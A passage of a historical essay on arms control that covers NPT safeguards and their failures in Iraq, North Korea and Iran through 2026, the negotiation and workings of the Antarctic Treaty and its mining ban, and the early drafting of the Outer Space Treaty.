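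The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together, despite their rivalry. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts in Geneva, leaving the article on safeguards blank because they could not yet agree on it. Each had an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, including its own allies. The United States did make a concession by dropping a proposed NATO fleet with jointly owned nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. That was a modest sacrifice by the tests set out earlier, though the plan already had little support in Europe.

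Article VI, however, did not slow the arms race. The world's stock of warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet, rose from under 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, but most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended and afterwards, under separate agreements between the two powers. The last of those, New START, expired in February 2026. The treaty also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, and the agency visits a few of them.

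### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors into the sites it declared. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor, Osirak, and Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors working under a Security Council resolution found a large programme, part of it at a research centre their colleagues had been visiting. According to Miller, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

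The accounting had worked for the material Iraq declared, nearly all of which was where it should have been, but inspectors had little practical means of looking for what a state left out. American intelligence had also missed the programme, partly because analysts expected Iraq to pursue a weapon through an energy programme. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq would need a foreign-supplied reactor to get a weapon by the 1990s.

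The IAEA did better in North Korea, where its inspectors detected a breach early, but other governments did not manage to stop it. In 1992 North Korea declared its plutonium, and IAEA analysis indicated that it had probably made more than it admitted, perhaps enough for one or two bombs. The agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants but later collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

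In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that adopt it also report their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of items such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice at a site where they are already working, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but the states that cause most concern can decline it or stop applying it.

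The agency has also tried to remove one reason for countries to make their own nuclear fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so any country that builds one to secure its fuel supply also comes closer to a weapon. In 2019 the IAEA began operating a fuel bank at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country under full safeguards can buy from it at market prices if it loses its normal supply for political reasons. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett.

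The bank is the nearest thing to the store of uranium that Eisenhower proposed in 1953, although none of its uranium comes from weapons. Countries don't have to give up enrichment to use it, and it holds only enough fuel for one reactor core, which would not reassure a country with a dozen reactors. Washington has pressed some buyers to agree not to make nuclear fuel at all, a condition known as the "gold standard". The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 and Taiwan did so later, as Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Miller advises against insisting on this condition, since buyers can turn to Russia, which doesn't require it.

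### The statistical dispute

Two political scientists have tried to measure whether peaceful help led to bombs, and they reached opposite-sounding answers.

Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The result held even for help that governments usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid lowers the cost of building a bomb, so a country that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one. He adds case studies of India and Pakistan, and concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

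The causation may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to collect civilian agreements. Fuhrmann's claim may also be too broad. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal in which Fuhrmann also took part. Kroenig's earlier research had pointed to the narrower danger of "sensitive" help with enrichment, plutonium separation or bomb designs. If such help is the main cause of proliferation, the lesson is to restrict a few technologies, but if Fuhrmann is right, even a training course carries some risk.

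Evidence about the IAEA itself also supports Fuhrmann. The agency carries out its duty to spread the benefits of atomic energy through its technical cooperation programmes, and Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found these programmes raise the probability of proliferation.

Miller studied only power reactors. His data cover each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and record whether a power reactor was running or under construction and whether the country began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

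| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

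Countries that build nuclear power stations are also richer and more industrial, which could account for the pattern in the second row. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high for countries with an energy programme, a difference he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The estimated effect of energy programmes was negative in seven of his nine models and statistically significant in none.

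A rate of 0.51 percent over 780 country-years amounts to only about four countries, so reclassifying one can change the results. Without Iran, whose power reactor was unfinished when its weapons work began, the raw association weakens considerably. If North Korea counts as having had an energy programme, the success rates become 50 percent with such a programme and 28.5 percent without one. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power. They are good evidence that power stations don't have a large effect, but much weaker evidence that they have no effect at all.

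His explanation is political. An energy programme brings foreign suppliers, visible buildings and inspectors, so others are less likely to underestimate a bomb project beside it. But they are more likely to overestimate one (48.1 percent of assessments against 15.2 percent), so the extra attention causes some alarm. An energy programme also gives suppliers something to withhold. American officials had noticed this by December 1957, when a National Security Council paper argued that exports would help win acceptance of safeguards.

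The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Miller deliberately leaves out research reactors, and says that testing nuclear know-how in general would be close to a tautology, since building a bomb requires some. He also accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA aid may raise the odds while power stations don't. This distinction matters a great deal for judging Atoms for Peace, because the plutonium in India's first device came from a research reactor, and research reactors and training were most of what the programme delivered in its first decade.

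### Did sharing spread the bomb or contain it?

India is the best evidence that sharing spread the means to build weapons. It got the reactor, the heavy water and much of the training from abroad, on a promise of peaceful use. It did not finish a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own until 1985, so the foreign help probably saved it many years. Other countries learned from civilian industry less directly. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment company to Pakistan in the 1970s, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Dozens of countries came close enough to choose whether to build weapons. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or plutonium-separation facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes.

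The best evidence on the other side comes from countries that wanted or considered a bomb and found that they depended on their suppliers. Sweden planned in the late 1940s to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, but its reactors needed American heavy water, supplied for peaceful use. When Sweden changed to a cheaper design in the 1960s, it needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials discussing American demands said they had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from Washington, and Canada would not supply it with reactors unless it dropped a plan to separate plutonium. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

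All three relied on the United States for more than fuel, as Miller acknowledges. Threats to withdraw military protection probably mattered more to the governments in Taipei and Seoul than threats to stop supporting their nuclear power stations. France fuelled its reactors with its own uranium and faced no sanctions. It made electricity and plutonium for bombs in the same plants.

Both verdicts seem right, but about different years. Before the NPT, suppliers spread the technology faster than they spread inspection, and India benefited from the gap. After 1970, suppliers could use the same trade to demand inspection, and the promise in Article IV gave other countries a reason to accept it. It is harder to settle whether the later controls depended on the early generosity. Fischer thought the technology would have spread anyway. Israel and North Korea built their weapons programmes largely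 in secret and without power stations, which suggests that refusing to share would not have stopped a determined state. Refusal might still have delayed several others until the inspectors were ready.

### Safeguards in 2026

The IAEA now applies safeguards in about 190 states and, in a normal year, carries out some 3,000 inspections and other visits. On most of them inspectors find nothing wrong, and the visits attract no attention. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009, but the most urgent case is Iran.

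Iran's nuclear programme began with Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967. In 2010, Iran said it was enriching uranium to 20 percent to fuel that reactor. Iran belongs to the NPT and claims a right to enrich uranium under Article IV. A 2015 agreement limited its stocks of enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began enriching to 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes most of the work needed to get there.

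On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

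In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran has not shown the agency the plant's design plans either, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. Its guidelines call for monthly checks, but it has been unable to verify the stock since the bombing began, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that it could yield up to ten bombs, though he added that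 this did not mean Iran had one.

The size of the stock is known only because inspectors measured it before the war. Until June 2025, safeguards did what their designers intended, which was to show other governments how close Iran was to a weapon. They could not make those governments agree on a response, and two of them attacked Iran, which ended the inspections.

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, in September 2026. Iran says it remains committed to safeguards but will not discuss resuming them fully while the American president threatens further attacks. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The board has reported Iran to the Security Council before, in 2006, but inspectors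 still need Iran's consent to enter.

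## The Antarctic Treaty, 1957 to 2026

Parties to the Antarctic Treaty must let inspectors into their Antarctic bases, whereas Iran can keep inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites. The Soviet Union accepted the Antarctic rule in December 1959, although it had resisted thorough inspection of its own territory since the Baruch Plan.

### Claims and suspicions

By the 1940s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. Most of the claims are wedges that meet at the South Pole. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, where in 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. No country claimed the large wedge between 90° and 150° west.

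The United States recognised none of these claims. In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held that discovering land gave no title to it unless people then settled there. From 1934, however, the United States reserved whatever rights American explorers might have earned. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes two decades in which officials quietly prepared a possible claim. In 1938 the Secretary of State advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth to claim land as a private citizen, but refused to put the advice in writing. After the war the Navy sent the largest expedition yet, Operation Highjump, partly to train men in the cold and partly to extend American sovereignty.

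The Soviet position was similar. The Soviet Union recognised no claims and made none, but it insisted on taking part in any settlement, arguing that a Russian expedition under Bellingshausen had discovered the continent in 1820.

In May 1957 Boggs circulated a draft American policy on Antarctica (*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, 1957). It described the continent's strategic significance as "remote" and its economic value as slight, yet one of its objectives was to "exclude our most probable enemies". The draft set 1 January 1959 as the target date for an American claim. If the United States claimed the unclaimed areas, it and seven friendly governments would together have claimed all of Antarctica.

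One option in the 1957 draft was to keep the Soviet Union out by having those eight run the continent jointly. An attached State Department paper suggested presenting this as a "dramatic Free World initiative" to develop the area "in the interest of all mankind". The same phrase went into the treaty's preamble two years later.

### A scientific truce

The target date was chosen because American officials did not want to spoil the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries were working in Antarctica: the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. They worked on the understanding that their research would neither strengthen nor weaken any country's claim. An American meteorologist spent a winter at the main Soviet station, and a Soviet meteorologist spent one at an American base.

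The truce was useful because nobody could have removed the Soviets. They had put all their stations in the sector that Australia claims. Australia hurriedly invited them after they announced their plans, but they ignored the invitation, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). This secret estimate, which the American intelligence services agreed on in February, counted five Soviet bases, with a sixth on the way, and predicted that the Soviets would stay when the programme ended.

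American officials disagreed about what to do next. At a meeting in January 1958, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, worried that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot", because New Zealand claimed the land around the main American base. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) also records that he preferred for Australia, New Zealand and the United States to assert sovereignty together.

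Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the United States should be ready to claim territory, and opposed putting Antarctica under an international regime. Paul Daniels, the diplomat in charge of the subject, answered that the Soviets would probably remain whatever happened, and that a regime including them would give Americans a better chance to see what they were doing. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records the exchange. When the proposal reached the National Security Council, Burke added that Moscow might suggest the same arrangement for other parts of the world.

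Eisenhower sided with the diplomats. On 3 May 1958 he invited the other eleven countries to negotiate a treaty. In 1948 most of the claimants had rejected an American plan for joint control. According to Muntean, they agreed to talk this time because the research programme had shown that the rivals could work side by side, and because the United States had taken up the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero's idea that countries would keep their claims but not enforce them. Diplomats held 60 confidential meetings before the formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959. They signed the treaty on 1 December.

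The timing was lucky. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had visited the United States that September, and talks on a nuclear test ban were making progress. Beck's *Fifty years on* points out that five months after the signing, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed.

### The articles

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* forbids new territorial claims. It also lets claimants sign without renouncing anything, lets the United States and the Soviet Union keep any "basis of claim" they have, and does not require any country to recognise another's claim. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. A station built after the treaty took effect in 1961 therefore cannot serve as evidence of ownership, which removed one of the main reasons to race for territory.

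Article I bans military measures but lets countries use military personnel and equipment for science. This exception was unavoidable because navies and air forces supplied most of the stations. However, it leaves a problem that Burke raised before the negotiations began, which is that bombers can use the same airfields as scientists.

The negotiators nearly left a similar gap for nuclear explosions. The United States preferred to keep the option of using them in civil engineering. A month before the signing, Australia and Argentina jointly proposed allowing non-military explosions after notice and consultation. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, the Soviet delegation wanted to delete the exception, arguing that it would undermine Article I and make inspection harder. Argentina, Chile and New Zealand also preferred a total ban.

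Article V, as signed, makes no exception for "peaceful" explosions of the kind India later claimed. It doesn't ban reactors, and the United States ran a small one at its McMurdo base from 1962 to 1972. *Particular generalisation* (Moore, 2008) gives the contemporary anti-nuclear movement part of the credit for the treaty and describes American policy as less enlightened than its reputation. The conference record fits the second point better than the first. The pressure at the conference came from nearby southern governments, and the Soviets, despite their arguments, said they could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject.

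Article VII allows each consultative party (a state with a vote) to appoint observers from among its own citizens. Observers may enter any station or installation at any time, and their government may photograph any area from the air. Only their own country can prosecute observers for what they do there. The advance notice that governments owe each other must also cover military personnel and equipment. But observers can inspect a ship only where it is loading or unloading in Antarctica, and Article VI leaves navies their ordinary rights on the high seas. The Outer Space Treaty later borrowed from these provisions for the Moon.

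Under Article IX, the consultative parties meet to recommend measures to their governments, and a measure takes effect only when all those governments have approved it. This gives a veto to each of the twelve founders and to every state that has since earned a vote.

### Why Moscow accepted inspection

Moscow's reasons must partly be inferred, but the CIA estimate of February 1958 is a good guide because it predicted what the Soviets would demand, and the treaty gave them nearly all of it.

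| What American intelligence expected Moscow to want | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Status at least equal to that of the seven claimants | A full vote at the meetings (Article IX) |
| Recognition as a claimant, or the cancellation of all claims | No duty to recognise any claim, and no loss of Soviet rights (Article IV) |
| Unanimous decisions | Approval by every consultative party (Article IX) |
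| Freedom to go anywhere | Freedom of research, and no closed areas (Articles II and VII) |

The Soviets also had little to lose from inspection in Antarctica. American observers would find weather instruments and tractors there, whereas inspectors under the Baruch Plan would have learned how far behind Soviet industry was. The observers would work for their own government rather than for an agency the West might dominate, and Soviet observers could inspect American stations in return.

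Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, told senators that inspection in Antarctica would provide experience for future agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament. Any effect was slow, since the Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections of missile sites at home until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It had nothing to hide in Antarctica, and the experience of inspection there did little to change its mind about sites it wanted to keep secret.

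New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The next year an American team visited several countries' bases, including two Soviet ones. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told its members to remember that all the countries in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. In CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, an analyst who had led an inspection for the State Department counts 60 inspections up to early 2024, 17 of them American. The Soviet Union made little use of its right to inspect, probably because it opposed inspections elsewhere. Russia joined the United States in two inspections in 2012.

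Inspections are polite in practice. In 2020 an American team inspected an Italian station, a South Korean station and a site where China was building a new base. The team gave about 36 hours' notice as a courtesy, saw everything it asked to see and found no weapons. Reporting is less reliable. By 2023 only ten of the 29 consultative parties had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. CSIS considers the reports more informative than inspections, because inspectors reach few places and the journeys are expensive.

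### How much the rivals gave up

A sceptic can say that the treaty banned what nobody intended to do. In 1958 American intelligence had no evidence of Soviet military interest in the continent beyond the value of the scientific data. It considered missile tests and bases for submarines or aircraft possible but unlikely. Beck describes the continent's strategic usefulness as essentially negative, because each side mainly wanted to deny it to the other. He quotes John Heap, a British official who worked on polar affairs for nearly thirty years and believed that a "fear of chaos" moved the negotiators, rather than altruism. Heap thought they gained little from the treaty but that each had something to lose without it.

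Soviet intentions in Antarctica nevertheless caused plenty of alarm. In June 1959 an American trade magazine ran an article called "Red threat from Antarctica", and in October the *New York Times* warned that Soviet launching pads there could be used to blackmail the Southern Hemisphere. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, met similar fears in Australia and New Zealand. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expansion in Antarctica to the US Position* collected reports of Soviet interest in nuclear-powered submarines for polar research and in launching satellites. According to the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019), fear of a Soviet nuclear deployment was one reason Washington led the negotiations.

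All of this concerns what the other side might do, and it includes no plan for a base, no budget and no order to a military unit. The missiles and submarines of the time would also have been of little use so far from their targets and supplies. The military articles therefore do badly on the first of the three tests, whether a state gave up something it wanted and was able to do. They were still worth having, because each government might have moved first for fear that the other would, and inspection made it easier to check whether that fear was justified.

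Giving up a territorial claim was a more substantial sacrifice for the United States. The government had chosen a date and an area for a claim, and in early 1958 the Joint Chiefs still favoured making one. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1960 by 66 votes to 21, some opponents objected because the United States had not claimed any territory. Eisenhower had already decided that a claim was not worth making, so the treaty did not force him to drop it. But it has bound every president since, and giving up the right to claim territory was a larger concession for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which American intelligence did not expect to make a claim anyway.

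Conduct changed mainly among the claimants. Britain and Argentina had come close to fighting at Hope Bay before the treaty. In 1982 they fought a war over the Falkland Islands, north of the treaty area, but neither carried it into Antarctica, and their delegates kept meeting under the treaty. The superpowers had less to change, since neither had a military base in Antarctica. The treaty did rule out another Operation Highjump, at least as a training exercise. Intercontinental missiles then made southern launch sites even less attractive, so neither superpower was seriously tempted by them. The current worry is equipment with both scientific and military uses, such as ground stations that track satellites.

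Others could certainly have seen a base being built. No inspection has uncovered a military base or a weapons test, so it is unknown whether anyone would have responded effectively. The treaty has no equivalent of the IAEA's board and provides no penalties.

### Malaysia and the club

The twelve governments that signed the treaty "in the interest of all mankind" had not consulted other countries. India tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly in 1956, partly because it feared that the continent would become a nuclear test site. The United States did not invite India to the negotiations, and an American policy paper of 1959 argued for keeping the United Nations out to avoid "political maneuvering". American officials still cared how the arrangement looked to countries outside both blocs. One of them, Henry Dater, wrote in July 1959 that these countries were watching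 America's capacity to lead an effort for the benefit of all mankind, and added that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

The strongest challenge came from Malaysia. In September 1982 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly that uninhabited lands belonged to the international community, just as the seabed did, and that Antarctica was the largest of them. He argued that countries with claims should give them up and either let the United Nations administer the land or hold it in trust for everyone. The law of the sea convention was about to open for signature, and the consultative parties had begun private talks on Antarctic minerals. A few rich countries therefore seemed ready to divide up a continent just as the rest of the world was establishing a right to the ocean floor.

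In 1983 Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got the "Question of Antarctica" onto the Assembly's agenda. Critics objected to the closed meetings, the cost of earning a vote and apartheid South Africa's seat. From 1985 the Assembly passed resolutions by large majorities, and most treaty parties refused to take part in the votes.

The consultative parties replied that any member of the United Nations could join the treaty, that it had kept the peace and made research available to everyone, and that reopening it would revive the dispute over sovereignty. Mahathir's comparison with the seabed also failed on one point, because seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica while none claimed the deep ocean floor. The parties backed up their argument by giving votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China in 1985, and by inviting members without a vote to observe the meetings. Having a vote gave several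 of the most powerful developing countries a reason to defend a system they might otherwise have attacked.

The campaign faded. The Assembly adopted its resolutions on Antarctica by consensus from 1994 and stopped taking up the subject regularly after 2005, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011. The consultative parties had the stronger argument about peace, but not about representation. Joining costs little, but voting requires a research programme that most poor countries cannot afford. Yet no state has lost its vote for letting its research lapse, and Daily Maverick (2025) reports that the parties have never agreed how much science is enough to qualify for one.

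### The mining ban

Only minerals could have given mankind's interest in Antarctica a cash value. Governments began to worry about oil exploration at the consultative meeting of 1972, and in 1974 President Richard Nixon decided that the United States would seek agreed rules and oppose any commercial mining during the talks. The talks led to the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which the parties adopted in 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

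France and then Australia announced in 1989 that they would not ratify the convention. It could not take effect without the claimant states, so these refusals ended it. Environmental groups had campaigned hard against it, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska that March had strengthened their case. The parties instead negotiated the Madrid Protocol, which bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. It was signed in October 1991 and has been in force since January 1998.

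This ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. Muntean traces the mistake to the American position in the negotiations. The administration of George H. W. Bush was the last to accept the protocol, because it wanted the ban to end after a fixed period. Congress had already passed laws favouring an indefinite ban, and some senators objected, so the administration settled for a change in the amendment rules after fifty years.

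Until January 2048, every consultative party must agree to any amendment. After that date, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. Changing the ban would then take these steps:

1. A majority of the parties at the conference votes for the change, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991.
2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all 26.
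3. A binding legal regime for mining is in force, with a means of deciding whether any mining is acceptable.

Each of the 26 would therefore still have a veto. The weak point is that any party may withdraw from the protocol, with two years' notice, if an amendment adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years. A determined state could escape the ban this way, but only after most of the others had voted to change it.

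People made the same mistake about the original treaty. It allows a review conference after thirty years, and many commentators took this to mean that the treaty would end in 1991. Beck found the error even in the writings of Paul Daniels, who had helped to negotiate it. No review took place in 1991, and a declaration that year celebrated the treaty's success.

States have given up very little under the mining ban so far. Nobody knows how much ore or oil could be recovered, and working under moving ice so far from any market would be extremely expensive. The protocol will seriously constrain states only if mining starts to look profitable.

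### Consensus in 2025 and 2026

The 29 consultative parties now meet every year, and each has a veto. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Daily Maverick that the United States registered late for the mid-2025 meeting in Milan and contributed little else. At the previous year's meeting it had contributed more than a tenth of the significant papers. The change led to speculation that Washington was losing interest. In January 2026, however, the State Department reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty and carried out a surprise inspection to answer questions about possible security threats (Muntean, 2026, *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*). The inspectors visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations.

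The parties welcomed the inspection report when they met in Hiroshima in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). They also created two small protected areas and revised the management plans of thirteen others. The meeting's scientific advisers had confirmed, under criteria the parties had adopted, that the emperor penguin is endangered because the sea ice it breeds on is shrinking. An overwhelming majority wanted to make it a specially protected species. The proposal failed because China and Russia opposed it, as Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reported.

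Canada, Belarus and Turkey applied for voting rights, but none received them. The host's communiqué does not name the objectors. The parties agreed to keep discussing a framework for tourism, which is growing quickly. The *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) from ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow".

Most of the discussion is private, so outsiders find it hard to see who blocks what. The meeting's own rules require a public opening session, but successive hosts have restricted it (Daily Maverick, 2026). The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting did appear less than a month after it ended, possibly faster than ever before, following pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026).

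The veto protects old agreements as well as blocking new ones. A state that wanted to weaken the mining ban today would need the consent of all the others, including those whose penguin proposal China and Russia defeated. But unanimity works much better for keeping a fixed prohibition than for managing a changing environment. A separate commission, created by a 1980 convention to manage fishing and protect marine life around Antarctica, also decides by consensus. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that in late 2026 the commission's members again failed to agree on protection for the waters west of the Antarctic Peninsula, making it the tenth year in a row without a new marine protected area.

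## Negotiating the Outer Space Treaty, 1957 to 1967

In September 1960, nine months after the signing of the Antarctic Treaty, Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to agree on similar rules for space. Countries would not claim the Moon or the planets, or fight on them. They would keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and the United Nations would verify every launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains versions of all these rules except UN verification of launches.

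### The law before the treaty

The Soviet Union did not ask other countries for permission to fly Sputnik over them in October 1957, as it would have had to for an aircraft, but no government objected. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes how Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, welcomed the lack of objections and thought that writing rules too early would invite conflict. Governments did not object to later launches either, so a right to fly satellites over other countries was emerging without negotiation. This right was especially valuable to the United States, which wanted to photograph Soviet territory from orbit.

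A more ambitious proposal came in February 1961, when the Inter-American Bar Association issued a "Magna Carta of Space", mainly the work of the New York lawyer William Hyman. It would have made space and celestial bodies the common property of all people and banned war there forever, but it won little support. A temporary UN committee had suggested in 1959 that some form of international administration might suit the Moon and planets. According to Dembling and Arons (1967) in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, the committee gave the question no priority because it expected neither settlement nor large-scale mining soon. Governments therefore set aside joint management before they began to negotiate about space, though they later tried it on the seabed.

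They moved instead through three General Assembly resolutions and a treaty on nuclear tests.

| Date | Text | What it added | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1961 | Resolution 1721 | International law applies in space; all states may explore and use it, and none may appropriate it | No |
| 5 August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Yes, for its parties |
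| 17 October 1963 | Resolution 1884 | States should not put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | No |
| 13 December 1963 | Resolution 1962 | Exploration should serve all mankind; states answer for national activities and for damage; astronauts are "envoys of mankind" | No |

The test ban was the only one of the four that could require the rivals to give something up immediately. It let them continue testing underground, provided that no radioactive debris left their territory. It did not ban putting a bomb in orbit, which resolution 1884 only asked states not to do.

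The benefit clause for space began as the first principle of General Assembly resolution 1962. *Outer Space as the Province of Mankind* (Hobe, 2007) reports that both superpowers had already used the idea in their own declarations of 1962 and 1963. The resolution passed unanimously, which made it useful evidence of what states accepted, but a government that later rejected the principle would not have breached a treaty.

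### Why both sides were in a hurry

In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that it would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. Early in 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing there, and an American one followed about four months later. Lawyers at the State Department worried that astronauts might arrive before there was any binding rule against territorial claims. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966.

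Secretary of State Rusk also wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War, and to give other governments less time to raise awkward subjects. The main one was communications satellites, in which the United States had a commercial lead.

Soviet motives are harder to document. Moscow first wanted to wait for the General Assembly's autumn session. On 17 June it reversed itself and suggested starting talks before 12 July, the date Washington had proposed. It probably shared the American worry about claims. Neither country could be sure of landing people on the Moon first, and a ban on claims would protect whichever came second.

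The speed of the negotiations affected what the treaty could include. The 28 members of the Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS, the UN's space committee, chose general principles over detailed rules, and left separate agreements on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage until later. Both superpowers had included an article on settling disputes in their drafts, but they never agreed on how disputes should be settled. Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation, recalls in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* that neither pressed the point because they wanted to finish. As a result, the treaty names no court or panel that could decide what "benefit" means.

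### The two drafts

Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June 1966. Goldberg later recalled that they already agreed on 80 percent of the content when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. Much of the agreed content came from the Antarctic Treaty and the earlier resolutions.

| Subject | American draft | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of space | All of space |
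| Reports on activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | As far as "feasible and practicable" |
| Visits to bases on the Moon | "at all times" | By agreement, on a basis of reciprocity | On a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable notice |
| Tracking stations in other countries | No provision | Equal treatment for every space power | Hosts "consider" requests on an equal basis |
| Military equipment on the Moon | Allowed for peaceful purposes | No exception for it | Allowed for peaceful exploration |
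| Private companies | No provision | Governments are responsible for them | Governments are responsible for them |

The Americans readily accepted a treaty covering all of space instead of the narrower scope they had proposed, because it did not interfere with their plans. In return, the Soviet delegation agreed to discuss reports and visits, which its own draft had left out. It took longer to accept an exception for military equipment, which it argued would create a loophole. The Americans answered that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research.

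### How the benefit clause moved

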